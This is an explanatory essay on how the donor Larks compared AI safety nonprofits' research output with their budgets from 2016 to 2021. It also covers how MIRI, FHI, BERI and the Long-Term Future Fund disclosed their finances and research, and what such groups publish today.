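# Public reporting of spending and research by AI safety nonprofits

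## How Larks compared charities' research with their budgets

AI safety research tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including human extinction. Nonprofits do much of this work, including independent charities and university centres funded by grants and gifts. Donors choosing between them would like to know how much each one spends and what research it produces, but this information is not always easy to find. From 2016 to 2021, a donor writing under the name Larks published a yearly review that compared the organisations' research with their budgets.

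The reviews appeared each December on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as possible with their giving and careers. Larks had a background in institutional investing and wrote for donors with no inside knowledge. Each review was meant to help someone who had ignored the field all year choose where to give about as well as anyone could without interviewing the researchers. Larks had been a summer fellow at one of the reviewed charities and had once applied for a job at another, and so was less of an outsider than those readers.

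Larks likened the job to that of GiveWell, which compares global health charities for donors, and to that of a securities analyst, who does something similar for people buying shares. As far as Larks knew, nobody had done it for AI safety. Open Philanthropy, a very large funder of the field, had assessed one charity in 2016 without comparing it with any other. But GiveWell can count years of life gained and an analyst can count profits, while no one can measure how much a paper reduces the risk from AI. Larks warned from the start that the comparison would involve a lot of judgement.

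### Reading the papers

Larks began with a year's worth of papers, counting each year from the previous December to November because the reviews came out in December. Larks considered what each paper added to the field, and gave little credit to papers that researchers with no interest in safety would have written anyway. When several groups had written a paper together, Larks gave most of the credit to the first author's organisation.

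Larks's early reviews also considered how finished the work was. In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley charity that does mathematical research on AI, told Larks that a set of results posted on an online research forum was among its main achievements of the year. Larks found the results interesting but held off reviewing them until MIRI had written them up as papers, since outsiders could hardly judge them in their existing form. Larks wrote that MIRI's research was possibly speeding up if the forum posts were included, but 2017 looked like a down year based on papers alone.

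Larks gave charities little or no credit for outreach, conferences and popular writing, arguing that no one could say which group had caused the growing interest in AI risk, and that progress would have to come from convincing AI researchers through good technical work. The second argument is a view about strategy, and a donor who rejected it would learn much less from the reviews about a group like the Future of Life Institute, whose main work, by Larks' account, was building consensus among AI researchers. Larks thought the institute plausibly deserved some credit for making AI safety respectable but could not tell how much.

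Larks's reading was also incomplete for university groups that publish a lot. By 2021 the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), at the University of California, Berkeley, was publishing so many papers that Larks covered only a sample. Larks acknowledged that this understated CHAI's output more than any other group's, and that a small group with a single report would have all its work covered. Academic centres also produce more work that has little to do with extinction risk, so it is hard to say how large the error was.

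It may also be too soon to tell which recent papers are important. In *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review*, Alex Flint, who had commented on drafts of the first two reviews, praised Larks for judging each paper's quality as well as counting papers. But Flint thought the depth of a piece of research was very difficult to assess, and doubted that anyone could easily say which work from 2012 or 2018 had really advanced the understanding of AI safety, even with several years' hindsight. Larks was also cautious about these judgments, having generally not checked the proofs. Larks found wordy papers easier to judge than technical ones, but believed the technical ones were much more valuable. This is probably the weakest point of the method, and better disclosure would not fix it, because most donors may be unable to understand a paper even when it is public.

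### Asking for the accounts

Most of the papers were public, but the budgets often were not, so Larks emailed each organisation a few simple questions. The replies typically gave the organisation's recent spending, its plan for the next year, and its cash and promised grants. Larks later also asked who had joined or left, and found organisations far more willing to mention arrivals than departures. Beyond these emails, Larks relied mainly on public sources, reasoning that readers can check them and that inside information favours whoever one happens to know socially.

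Charities gave Larks many of the spending figures in the reviews privately, by email, and these became public only because Larks printed them. A good part of the field's apparent openness about money in these years therefore depended on one donor with a day job asking charities for their figures. The answers varied in quality. In 2018, for example, CHAI sent detailed accounts, while others sent only rough numbers.

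From the answers Larks worked out each organisation's runway, meaning how long it could operate on the money it already held or that funders had promised. The formula in the 2021 review was:

runway in years = (cash + pledged grants) ÷ next year's planned budget

CHAI had about $11 million in cash and pledges and planned to spend $1.75 million in 2022, so it had enough for a little over six years at that rate. AI Impacts, a small Berkeley group that studies questions such as when human-level AI might arrive, had about $340,000 and planned to spend $650,000, so it had enough for about half a year.

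Larks called this a very naive calculation and treated it as a rough measure of urgency. AI Impacts had a half-year runway largely because it planned to nearly triple its spending. At its 2021 rate of $240,000 a year, the same money would have lasted about seventeen months, so a donor would have been wrong to take the half-year figure as a sign of imminent closure. Rethink Priorities, a research consultancy, had about $5.5 million in cash and pledges but could not spend the restricted part on operations, and put its own runway at sixteen months. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford told Larks that runway was not really a meaningful idea for it, since it had to fund every employee for several years in advance.

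Larks gave less weight to appeals from charities that wanted much more than about eighteen months of runway. Larks argued that money held in reserve could fund research now, at that charity or elsewhere, and that next year's donors could fund next year's work. Larks also thought large reserves raised the risk of a charity going rogue, because it would no longer have to convince donors of its value. Charities still have decent reasons to want a cushion, since donors are fickle and accidentally closing an organisation and starting another is expensive.

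Larks also argued in the 2018 review that an over-cautious charity would eventually end up with a budget of zero. A charity that wants a longer runway than donors will fund cuts its activities to make the money last. Donors then decide that the smaller programme needs less in reserve and give less, so the charity cuts again. Meanwhile, the money goes to groups that turn it into research faster.

Larks' threshold in that review was one year of reserves. A reader objected that a charity with an annual fundraising drive would then come close to bankruptcy every year. Larks replied that a charity with twelve months of reserves in December could raise nothing and still survive until the following December, when donors could rescue it. But Larks conceded that this was rather unfair to the other December donors, who would have to give first, and accepted eighteen months as more reasonable.

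### Where the money went in 2016 and 2017

Larks admitted in both 2017 and 2018 to having failed to find a scientific method for choosing charities, and decided where to donate by weighing each group's productivity against its resources. Larks published the decisions in rot13, a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so that readers could come to their own conclusions first.

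In 2016 Larks decided, in a passage written in code, to give to both MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford, with somewhat more going to MIRI. A smaller donation went to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small group with staff in several places. MIRI had spent about $1.75 million that year and FHI about $1.4 million. Because their spending was similar, the choice depended on their research. Larks was more confident that FHI's work would prove useful, because it dealt with the problem more directly. MIRI's work relied on a particular view of how AI would develop, and much of it might prove useless if general AI could be built just by adding enough layers to a neural network. But Larks believed that nobody else would do MIRI's research if MIRI did not. Of the five pieces of work that Larks rated most valuable that year, two came from MIRI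 and a third came partly from MIRI.

In 2017 Larks made significant donations to MIRI and GCRI and a much smaller one to AI Impacts. FHI had asked to be left out of that year's review. MIRI's spending had risen to about $1.9 million, and it had no paper to match its work from the year before on assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, which Larks refused to credit twice. Larks still thought MIRI was basically irreplaceable. The case for GCRI depended more on its spending of about $117,000, which Larks found shockingly low for what it had produced.

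A ratio of this kind measures average cost-effectiveness, the total research divided by the total budget. Donors need the marginal figure, or what the next $10,000 would buy, which can be much lower when an excellent group already has all the money it can use. Larks accounted for this separately by looking at runway and hiring plans. In 2017 Larks thought well of CHAI but gave it nothing because it was not looking for more money. In 2018 Larks ruled out the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind because small donors could not meaningfully support them.

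When Open Philanthropy assessed MIRI, it had tried a more direct approach by asking to focus on papers by recent hires, since new money presumably pays for new staff. Larks thought this was plausibly a mistake, because productive new hires can hide a decline among the founders, much as a company can buy growth to cover weakness in its core business. This is a fair warning against looking only at recent hires, but a charity's average output per dollar still doesn't show how much research an additional dollar would produce.

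Judging by track record also disadvantages new organisations, whose value lies mostly in the future. Larks thought this was correct, arguing that the newer a group is, the more of its money should come from people who know it closely, as with a startup. Larger pools of less expert money can follow once there is a record to check, as when a company goes public. CHAI's early years fit this model fairly well. It opened in 2016 with over $5 million from large funders, and Larks wished it luck and waited to see what it would produce. Two years later Larks reviewed its work in detail for the first time, was impressed, and decided to donate. This approach is harder on a new group that has no rich backer and needs money before it can produce anything.

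### GCRI and CSER in 2018

For example, in 2018 Larks compared GCRI with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge University group. Larks thought the two were fairly comparable because both studied a variety of existential risks, meaning threats to the survival of humanity, and mainly wrote about strategy. GCRI spent about $140,000 that year and had one full-time researcher. CSER's annual budget was around $1 million, about seven times as much, so it needed roughly seven times GCRI's output to match it per dollar. Larks was not sure that CSER had produced more at all. Larks thought GCRI looked significantly better and donated to it again.

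A donor needs both the papers and the budgets to reach this conclusion. A donor who saw only the papers would find two groups doing a similar amount of similar work and have no reason to prefer either. The budgets alone would show that one group spends less, but that group might be doing very little.

In the comments on the review, CSER's director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, thanked Larks and listed fourteen publications from the period that it had left out, several of them on subjects such as biodiversity and animal behaviour. This is a large omission, since Larks had discussed only about eight items from CSER at any length, one of them a modification to a computer game. It probably does not overturn the result. Larks had discussed nine papers from GCRI, and even with the additions CSER's list would be far less than seven times as long as GCRI's, though a count doesn't measure quality.

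GCRI had also told Larks of other considerations that might have affected the conclusion but that Larks could not disclose. Favouritism seems unlikely to explain the conclusion, as Larks had friends at CSER and not really any at GCRI. By 2021 Larks had so many conflicts of interest that readers should assume one with any organisation in the review, and another ethical constraint prevented Larks from disclosing them all individually. A reader suggested at least marking each conflict as mild or strong. Larks agreed that this would be much more useful, but said that the same constraint made it hard to reveal even that a conflict with a given group existed.

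Larks advised charities that wanted donors to judge them fairly to put their published research on their own websites, and was constantly shocked by how many did useful work but did not post it there. Larks found papers partly by looking through these sites, so a group that left its work off them risked getting no credit for it. Larks also advised charities to keep their sites accurate, having several times found incorrect information on them. In 2018, the contact address on one new group's site did not work.

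CSER had been an extreme case. In December 2016, several years after its founders had announced the centre, Larks found no published research on its website and urged it to publish. A year later the website listed at least some of its work. The criticism may have helped, but most of CSER's researchers had only started in mid-2016 and were beginning to finish papers by 2017 anyway.

In the 2016 review, Larks had asked charities for a little more than this. Larks wanted each charity to produce a short document every year, preferably in early December, with its main goals for the coming year and a frank account of how far it had met the previous year's goals. The document should also include a simple table of income and spending for the past three years, projections for the next year, and the number of employees. Some organisations already did this well, and Larks would have needed to send far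 fewer emails if all of them had.

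## MIRI's unpublished research and the loss of a regular donor

In November 2018 MIRI announced a policy of nondisclosure-by-default. It would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. The usual reason for such secrecy is information hazards, meaning true information that could cause harm if it spread. For example, a discovery that helps researchers control an AI system might also help a careless company build a more powerful one.

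MIRI had withheld or delayed research before. Larks knew of work from 2010 that MIRI had never released and had perhaps forgotten. MIRI had also taken almost six months to decide whether to publish logical induction, its 2016 work on unproved mathematical statements. But the new policy went much further. A year earlier, Larks had understood that MIRI's secret research would be largely in addition to its existing programmes, and now almost all of those programmes were becoming secret.

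In the 2018 review, Larks wrote that MIRI had published "essentially nothing" that year. The exceptions were mostly blog posts explaining its thinking. One series, *Embedded Agency*, described the problems an AI system faces when reasoning about a world that contains it. Larks found the series very clear but thought it offered little new to someone who had worked through MIRI's earlier papers. MIRI was generous with its time in trying to help Larks understand its work, but Larks still found the situation very awkward.

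### Paying for research that donors cannot read

Larks thought there were good reasons for secrecy. AI safety has many possible information hazards, and researchers who had to publish everything might avoid risky topics, much as people in business no longer put sensitive matters in emails. If preventing a catastrophe required secret research, someone would have to do it, and Larks was not sure anyone was much better placed than MIRI.

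Charlatans can exploit donors who fund any group that calls its work important but secret, while donors who refuse to fund such groups give researchers a financial reason to reveal dangerous information. Larks did not want to push anyone to publish too early for the sake of money, but also did not think donors should give to people just because those people say they are doing good things.

An outsider can't easily tell why a group is silent. Larks listed three simple explanations unrelated to hazards: the researchers might have produced nothing worth publishing, they might enjoy believing that they had exciting secrets, or they might be doing something bad and not want to get caught. Larks did not accuse MIRI of any of these. In 2019 Larks added that MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent, which suggested that they at least believed in the work. But Larks also wrote that talented, reclusive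 teams had often spent years on pointless projects. Self-deception is probably the hardest of these explanations to rule out, because honest, well-meaning people can deceive themselves too.

Larks considered a few ways to trust research without reading it. One was to rely on the researchers' character, if they had impeccable morals and a moral code the donor understood. Larks did not think this was true of MIRI or of many other organisations, and good character would not protect against self-deception anyway.

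Large donors could also read the secret work and vouch for it to everyone else. This is the most practical of the ideas because a large donor can hire an expert, which a small donor usually can't. Larks knew of no such arrangement at MIRI, though one could have existed in secret. Small donors would also have to trust the large donor's judgement, and a charity whose large donors were satisfied might decide it no longer needed small ones.

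Finally, Larks wondered whether MIRI's employees might leak evidence of wrongdoing while keeping the hazardous research secret. Such leaks would expose only misconduct, so donors would not learn from them if an honest team was making no progress.

### Larks's donations from 2018 to 2020

In the coded part of the 2018 review, Larks decided to stop giving to MIRI. Larks had donated consistently for many years because they considered MIRI's work groundbreaking and hard to replace, but could not do so "in good faith" that year given MIRI's "lack of disclosure". Larks also noted that MIRI had large reserves and a bigger budget than any other organisation, except perhaps FHI. MIRI had said its reserves covered about a year and a half of expenses and it expected to spend around $4.8 million in 2019.

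Larks gave to CHAI and GCRI instead. The quality and volume of CHAI's work had impressed Larks, who also thought CHAI could put more extra money to good use than FHI could. GCRI had done well in the comparison with CSER. To avoid paying in advance for uncertain results, Larks also planned to start paying individual researchers for useful work they had already done, which would only be possible if Larks could see the work.

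In 2019 Larks again declined to donate to MIRI, giving the reason in nearly the same words. Larks gave to CHAI again, and also to GCRI, whose output had fallen, in case the drop was just bad timing. Larks also planned to donate to Ought, a San Francisco group testing ways to break hard questions into parts that people could check, and to the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations to make grants to small projects that donors could not easily find themselves.

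By 2020 Larks thought that MIRI had good people and a good track record, and that the little it released was strong, but could not support a large organisation "without tangible evidence for many years". Larks made significant donations to CHAI and the Long-Term Future Fund, and also expected to give to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university research groups.

Larks gave more than one reason for no longer donating to MIRI, so disclosure may not have been decisive. MIRI's budget had also grown quickly, and that alone might have led Larks to give elsewhere. The 2019 figures suggest, however, that disclosure mattered more than reserves. MIRI had about $9.35 million in cash and pledges and planned to spend $6.8 million in 2020, a runway of about 1.4 years. CHAI had a runway of about 2.2 years, and Larks gave to it despite acknowledging that its reserves made a gift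 less urgent. The effect of MIRI's budget is harder to separate from that of its secrecy, because any large budget with little public research will look poor by Larks's method.

Losing Larks's donations had no visible effect on MIRI, whose spending rose from $3.75 million in 2018 to about $6 million in 2019 and $7.5 million in 2020. One donor's refusal probably put very little pressure on MIRI to reveal anything dangerous. That worry would be much more serious if the large funders adopted the same rule. Larks had some reach among other donors, since *A Maximally Lazy Guide To Giving To Charity In 2019* listed Larks's review alongside the recommendations of GiveWell and Animal Charity Evaluators. Some readers may have followed Larks, but MIRI's growth suggests that it did not need their money.

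### Replies to the 2019 review

Larks also posted the 2019 review on LessWrong, a forum where many people interested in AI safety write. One commenter there had mixed feelings about MIRI's secrecy but did not worry that MIRI was abusing it. The commenter doubted that outsiders had checked MIRI's work much more when it was open, since most academics and companies had no interest in it. A few researchers, such as Paul Christiano and Wei Dai, had engaged with it, but they had mainly said they did not see why it would succeed. The commenter thought it unlikely that they would ever have proved it must fail.

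The commenter judged MIRI by whether its leaders thought clearly about AI risk in general, and had never relied on outside experts. The commenter found most of MIRI's technical papers confusing, and first understood what the research was for after reading *Embedded Agency*. The commenter also pointed out that MIRI had hesitated for months over logical induction, a real result, so its caution about publishing was not new and did not necessarily mean it was hiding failure. Nate Soares, who led MIRI, had reported progress under the new policy. He said MIRI had solved the first version of a problem about how an AI system could trust a successor it builds, although it had not published the solution.

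This is a good answer to anyone who thinks openness had kept MIRI's research under close scrutiny, but it is less helpful to a donor who does not already trust MIRI. The commenter believed Soares about the unpublished solution, but a stranger would have no particular reason to. Logical induction is a convincing example largely because MIRI eventually published it.

The commenter also teased Larks for worrying in one paragraph that MIRI might have no good research, and in the next that it was hiding the field's best research. But Larks did not know which was true, and either would be a problem. The commenter conceded that secrecy was bad for recruitment and public discussion, and that MIRI's yearly reports on its own progress and a small number of explicit results were among the main evidence available to outsiders. The commenter also said they would be sad if MIRI did not write up at least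 a few clear results in the following years.

A researcher whose work MIRI funded agreed that donors could fairly judge an organisation by its public output alone, but did not think this meant a charity should be disqualified for keeping other work private. The researcher compared private work to management overhead. Donors would prefer a charity to spend less on overhead, other things being equal, but a charity with high overhead can still be the best place to give. The policy was also less strict in practice than it sounded, as this researcher published the vast majority of their own work, and most of what they held back was early ideas.

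This seems the stronger reply, because donors do not have to take anything on trust. They can count the unpublished work as worth nothing and compare only what was published. In 2019, Larks called one of MIRI's papers excellent. The paper, written with researchers at FHI and OpenAI, was about how training could give an AI system goals its designers did not intend. But MIRI spent about three times as much as CHAI that year, and CHAI's researchers published a great deal. Larks could probably have reached the same decision by comparing published work, without penalizing MIRI for secrecy. The two approaches would differ more for a small, cheap charity that published one excellent paper a year and kept the rest of its work private.

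### Open Philanthropy and logical induction

Another commenter objected that MIRI had received at least one serious outside check, from Open Philanthropy, while its work was open. Open Philanthropy assessed MIRI in 2016, before the logical induction paper, and thought poorly of its research, comparing its output to that of an unsupervised graduate student. After the paper came out, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a substantial grant, and both commenters recalled that it did so because it liked the paper. The first commenter gave this as a reason for MIRI to write up some of its results.

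If they remembered correctly, one paper changed the mind of a funder much larger than Larks. This is decent evidence that seeing research can change funding decisions, but weaker evidence for publishing it, because a funder with expert advisers could have read the same paper in private. Small donors have no such access, so they depend much more on publication.

Even people who could read MIRI's published papers came to very different views of their value. One reader, who knew Oxford's doctoral students in mathematics, thought it plausible that MIRI's output matched that of some of the most talented students there, a much higher standard than the 2016 assessment had seemed to imply. The reader also noticed that the assessment had left out one paper, perhaps because one of the paper's authors advised Open Philanthropy. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's technical AI grantmaking, put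 the chance that MIRI's mathematical work on reliable AI systems would be very helpful at around 10%.

### How the research turned out

In December 2020, shortly after Larks posted that year's review, MIRI called the research directions it had begun in 2017 a disappointment. It was changing course, and some staff would leave. Larks added a note to the review reporting this, and wrote that it was unclear how much MIRI would disclose about its new research.

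So anyone who had kept giving to MIRI since 2018 had largely paid for research that MIRI came to see as unsuccessful. This does not show that Larks was right to be suspicious of secrecy. Open research often fails too, and Larks had never predicted that MIRI's would fail, only said that donors had no way to tell. MIRI also announced the failure when it could have stayed quiet, which counts against the idea that it was hiding something bad. The outcome best fits the simplest of Larks's explanations, that MIRI had produced little worth publishing, but even this is uncertain while the results stay private.

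There had also been a warning in 2019, when MIRI reported that its progress had been slower than expected. Larks gave this little weight, arguing that charities' reports on themselves differ mostly because some charities are more optimistic or salesy than others. The first LessWrong commenter thought that a somewhat negative report was less likely to be a sales pitch. In hindsight the commenter seems to have been right, and the report may have been more useful to donors than any paper MIRI published that year. Charities can partly solve Larks's dilemma by saying how well their research is going without revealing the research. Donors would still have to trust what they say, and should probably trust bad news more than good.

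Secrecy also made it harder for other researchers to learn from the failure. Larks had worried that hiding MIRI's best work would make the whole field look unproductive and put off newcomers. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* adds that, in some areas of research, nobody really knows what MIRI has tried, or what failed and how. Work on corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it, was a partial exception, because MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had linked to some papers on the subject and labelled them as failures. Without such a record, other groups may spend money on ideas that MIRI has already found not to work.

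MIRI had little need to win small donors back. In late 2020 it had about $13.4 million in cash and pledges, enough for about two years, and it did not run a formal fundraiser. By 2021 gifts of cryptocurrency had helped raise its holdings to about $30 million. That was enough for more than four years at the $6.5 million it had planned to spend in 2021, well beyond the eighteen months that Larks considered reasonable. MIRI now had the independence from donors that Larks had worried about. Since it had kept most of its research private, its recent publications were probably not what persuaded its largest supporters.

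MIRI has since put more of its effort into explaining the risks of AI to a general audience. It has also set up a small team to study technical questions about AI governance, mainly for policymakers and other governance researchers. Much of this work is public by nature, but not all of it. MIRI's staff also meet policymakers in Washington, and one staff member has written that the work aimed at policymakers has been less visible and that some of it will stay that way. Even if all of it were public, Larks's method would give MIRI little credit for the outreach.

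## Three organisations that told the public little

MIRI kept its research private but gave Larks figures for its spending and reserves. In 2021 FHI's researchers published plenty, including what Larks called an excellent paper on learning safely by imitating a teacher, but FHI did not tell Larks about its finances or who had joined or left. It could not share its finances because Oxford had apparently banned it from fundraising.

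Larks did not know the exact reason for the ban. A donor would have wanted to know why the university had stepped in, since the cause could have been a routine administrative dispute or something serious. Larks wrote that the lack of disclosure made due diligence on FHI very difficult, and guessed that its budget was fairly large. FHI apparently had enough money to last until it could raise funds again, which it expected to do in the new year.

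The university's rules probably explain FHI's silence better than any reluctance among its researchers. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which left FHI in 2021 partly to be more independent of Oxford, told Larks that it had about $3.5 million in cash, enough for two or three years. But even before the ban, FHI had asked to be left out of the 2017 review, and in 2019 it did not reply to Larks's emails about donations. The cause makes little difference to a donor using Larks's method, since the budget was unknown either way. FHI closed in April 2024.

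### BERI's missing section

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) helps university groups with things that are hard to do inside a university, such as hiring engineers and assistants. After Larks posted the 2018 review, BERI asked Larks to remove the section about it. Larks reluctantly agreed, as a professional courtesy, and withdrew any suggestion that BERI might be a good place to donate. The note that replaced the section did not include a reason for the request.

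The wording of the note suggests that Larks had written something at least partly favourable, so BERI was probably not trying to avoid criticism. But people who read the review after the section was removed learned only that BERI had not wanted it there, not what Larks thought of BERI. If every charity could withdraw like this, the review would compare only the charities that were happy with what Larks wrote.

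By 2021 BERI was sharing its figures. It had spent $2.8 million in 2020 and $2.3 million in 2021, and had about $2.4 million towards a planned 2022 budget of $2 million. That year someone from BERI also commented that the review had wrongly described BERI's board as the advisers of a separate grantmaker, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Larks corrected the error, which served readers much better than removing a section.

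Even with the accounts, BERI was hard to assess using Larks's method. It mainly supported other people's research and did not insist on credit, so some of the work it paid for did not mention it. It also seemed very unlikely to refuse requests from the groups it supported, so a donor had to judge BERI largely by those groups, which included FHI, CSER and CHAI. Donors could restrict a gift to one group, but Larks guessed that BERI would offset a small donor's restricted gift by spending correspondingly less of its other money on that group.

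### The Long-Term Future Fund in 2021

Larks's most detailed complaints about disclosure in 2021 concerned the Long-Term Future Fund, which Larks had planned to support in both 2019 and 2020. In 2019 Larks had praised one of its managers, Oliver Habryka, for publishing long explanations of the grants. There had been problems, such as incorrect numbers on the website, but Larks had expected some from a small organisation run by volunteers. By 2021 the managers could be paid and the Fund had said it intended to disclose more, so Larks expected significant improvement.

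The Fund's public reporting got worse. On 20 December 2021 the latest grant round on its website was from April, although the Fund had apparently completed two more. The figure given for all payouts "to date" was about eight months out of date and left out about 55 grants and $3.5 million. Larks put the Fund's grants for the whole year at about $4.96 million, so the figure seems to have missed around 70% of the year's money. Larks also could not find any mention on the site of several people who had worked as temporary managers that year.

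Larks thought these gaps were oversights, but the Fund had also decided to allow anonymous grants. It had made one in 2020, worth roughly 3% of that year's total. In November 2021, *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* (abergal and Jonas_, 2021) told all applicants to EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund and three others, that they could decline a public report. It said that declining would very rarely hurt an individual or a new organisation, and might slightly hurt an established one. The managers would still know who the applicants were, but donors would not.

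Several people had said they were not applying to the Fund because they did not want a public report, and the Fund wanted to reach such people. Someone might worry about future employers, for example, or need money for mental health support and not want that widely known. The Fund judged that supporting more people was worth the loss of transparency. Larks understood the appeal but objected that anonymity undermined donors' ability to oversee the Fund.

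One commenter on the announcement suggested that the Fund publish the amount given for each purpose without naming recipients. For example, it could report spending $100,000 on individuals' mental health in the last quarter. The commenter doubted that such grants were the best way to improve the long-term future and would be less likely to donate if the Fund made them. Other donors might be more likely to, but neither group could act on its view without knowing what the Fund paid for. The Fund's representative liked the idea but wanted recipients to be able to opt out of even very broad categories.

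This seems a decent compromise for a donor who mainly wants to know what kind of work the Fund supports. But a total for each category would not reveal favouritism. In 2019 Larks worried that some of the money might go to people because they belonged to the community rather than because their projects were good.

### Why Larks gave to the Fund anyway

In the coded part of the 2021 review, Larks wrote that many of the groups doing the best research were companies or already had enough money, and that others "do not provide the level of disclosure required for evaluation". Larks did not name these groups, though FHI fits the description.

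Larks then gave to the Long-Term Future Fund. Its public disclosure had been weak, but Larks thought its private disclosure was adequate and its support for individual safety researchers was extremely valuable. Larks wanted the Fund to have more than enough money, so that skilled people could confidently make a career out of its grants. BERI would probably have been Larks's second choice.

Larks had decided to stop giving to MIRI, but the Fund had shown Larks much more than MIRI had. Larks had seen drafts about the Fund's recent activities and the applications it had come close to funding in its May round, while MIRI had not opened its secret research in the same way. Larks estimated that 85% of the Fund's money had gone to grants Larks would have made, and thought none of the year's grants were significantly negative. Larks apparently needed enough information to judge an organisation, but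 did not insist that everyone else have it too.

Readers without that access could conclude much less. They could see the 85% figure but could not check it, because the Fund had not yet published write-ups for most of the year's grants. They did have Nuño Sempere's review of how the 2018 and 2019 grants had turned out, and Larks read its results as generally quite positive. John Wentworth had also suggested that the Fund was crucial in making independent safety research a viable occupation. But the Fund's managers had changed a fair amount since 2019, so readers could reasonably have thought well of its record and still have had little idea whether its 2021 grants were good.

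Larks also gathered a new kind of evidence that year by asking each organisation which other one it would be most excited to see funded. The Long-Term Future Fund was by far the most common answer, followed by the vague suggestion to fund something that seemed underfunded. Larks considered the result a significant point in the Fund's favour because people in the field know a lot about each other's plans and abilities.

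There are reasons to discount the survey a little. Larks warned that it probably favoured well-known and socially central organisations. Some charities may also have hoped to receive grants from the Fund themselves, though Larks thought this had little effect because any one charity could expect only a small share of the extra money. Some organisations declined to answer, and those on better terms with Larks were probably more willing to respond. Larks also gave no count of the votes, so readers could not check the size of the lead.

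Much of the case for the Fund therefore reached readers only through Larks. Larks had once suggested that a large donor might vouch for MIRI, and was now doing much the same for the Fund, while having conflicts of interest that could not all be disclosed. Larks repeated the warning about these conflicts next to the decision and said the decision should not be considered a recommendation.

In 2019 Larks had handled the problem more strictly, declining to evaluate the grants of Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund because of a conflict of interest. By 2021 that rule might have left no organisations to review. A completely independent reviewer would also have been hard to find, because Open Philanthropy gave so much of the field's money that, as Larks noted, virtually everyone capable of evaluating it had either taken its money or might want to. This does not mean that Larks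 judged the Fund unfairly, but most readers in 2021 could not check the grants themselves, so they needed to know who the reviewer's friends were.

### How the Fund reported its grants after 2021

EA Funds later launched a public database showing the recipient, amount and purpose of each public grant. The managers had found it slow to write up their reasons for every grant, and wanted to spend the time on applications instead. If the database is kept current, donors don't have to rely on old totals. It is less useful for judging the managers, because the short summaries don't explain why they thought a grant was worth the money.

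The Fund still published longer reports, at long intervals. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, covered sixteen months in one report, with 327 grants and $12.16 million paid out. Fifty-two recipients, whose grants were worth $1.41 million, had asked for no public report. The next report, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, covered 141 grants and about $5.4 million. In a version for LessWrong, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, in *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations*, gave the figures for privacy:

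| Period | Paid out | Recipients with no public report | Recipients listed anonymously |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 to April 2023 | $12.16 million | 52 ($1.41 million) | – |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | $5.36 million | 13 ($0.53 million) | 25 ($0.79 million) |

Grants with no public report equalled about 12% of the money paid out in the first period and 10% in the second. Including anonymous grants raises the second figure to about a quarter. That is a lot of money for donors to be unable to trace, although they could see the amount in the reports.

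The reports also gave acceptance rates, which fell from 37% of all applications to 19%. The drop doesn't prove that more donations would have done much good, because the Fund may have had less money to give or received weaker applications. The rates still help readers judge whether the Fund was short of projects.

The head of EA Funds had earlier told donors that it referred private grants to private funders, so that ordinary donors would not be paying for projects they could not see. But the 2023 report counted the 52 private recipients among the Fund's own grantees, which suggests that not all of them had been referred. When someone proposed letting people donate only to publicly reported projects, EA Funds replied that funging would probably cancel the effect. This is right if most grants are public, because the restricted gifts would pay for public grants that the Fund was going to make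 anyway and free other money for the private ones.

The head of EA Funds also said that the funds were mostly for donors happy to rely on the managers' judgement. A commenter replied that Giving What We Can, which advises people on where to donate, was recommending such funds to "most people". Few of those people could have had an opinion of the managers. The criticism seems fair, because new donors are probably the least able to make up for missing information with personal knowledge.

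The Fund's income could also be confusing. A reader commenting on *EA Funds a simple analysis of grants*, which used EA Funds' public data, noticed that donations from individuals had fallen while grants had risen. EA Funds might have been spending its savings, or large institutions might have been giving more. A reply confirmed that the donations dashboard left out institutional money, so readers couldn't tell which explanation was right from the dashboard alone.

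In 2026 the managers decided to step back and close the Fund. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that they did not pass the name to a new team mainly because the Fund's track record mostly reflected particular people's judgement. About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and other projects, which the old managers would still help choose. Another $0.9 million was to help start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. One commenter pointed out that many of the recipients would probably be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them, but thought this was inevitable in such a small field and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

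The old Fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. Its successor promises to be "transparent by default". According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, it will keep using the public database and initially publish quarterly reports that explain a representative selection of grants. Private grants will stay out of the database but count towards the published totals, which is close to what the commenter suggested in 2021. The new team has asked people to judge it by these reports and planned to publish the first before the end of 2026. Donors would be sensible to wait for that report, because the old Fund also said it would disclose more, and shortly afterwards Larks found its website eight months out of date.

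## What AI safety nonprofits publish now, and whether it moves donors

Larks had to email charities to find out what they spent. Donors can now look up many of these figures online, in documents that charities post or file with the government. FAR.AI, MATS and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) each have a web page for this. FAR.AI is a Californian research group that also runs events and a shared office, and MATS trains new AI safety researchers. CLR is a London charity that studies how to keep advanced AI from causing suffering on an enormous scale.

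### Three transparency pages

FAR.AI's page, *We are committed to transparency*, includes its tax returns for 2022 to 2024 and its application for tax exemption, but no budget or audited accounts. Donors have to look elsewhere on the site to see what research their money funded. FAR.AI also does paid consulting for AI companies, and promises to limit revenue from them to 10% of its total and to disclose the share.

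MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists the donor, date and amount of the gifts MATS has received since 2024, including one of $400, but doesn't report spending. Its only tax document is a 990-N for 2023, a short notice that very small organisations file instead of a full return. A donor can work out that MATS received about $20.9 million in cash in 2025, but not what it cost to train a researcher. About 96% of that money came from Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) and its main funder, Good Ventures. The only individual on the 2025 list gave $12,000.

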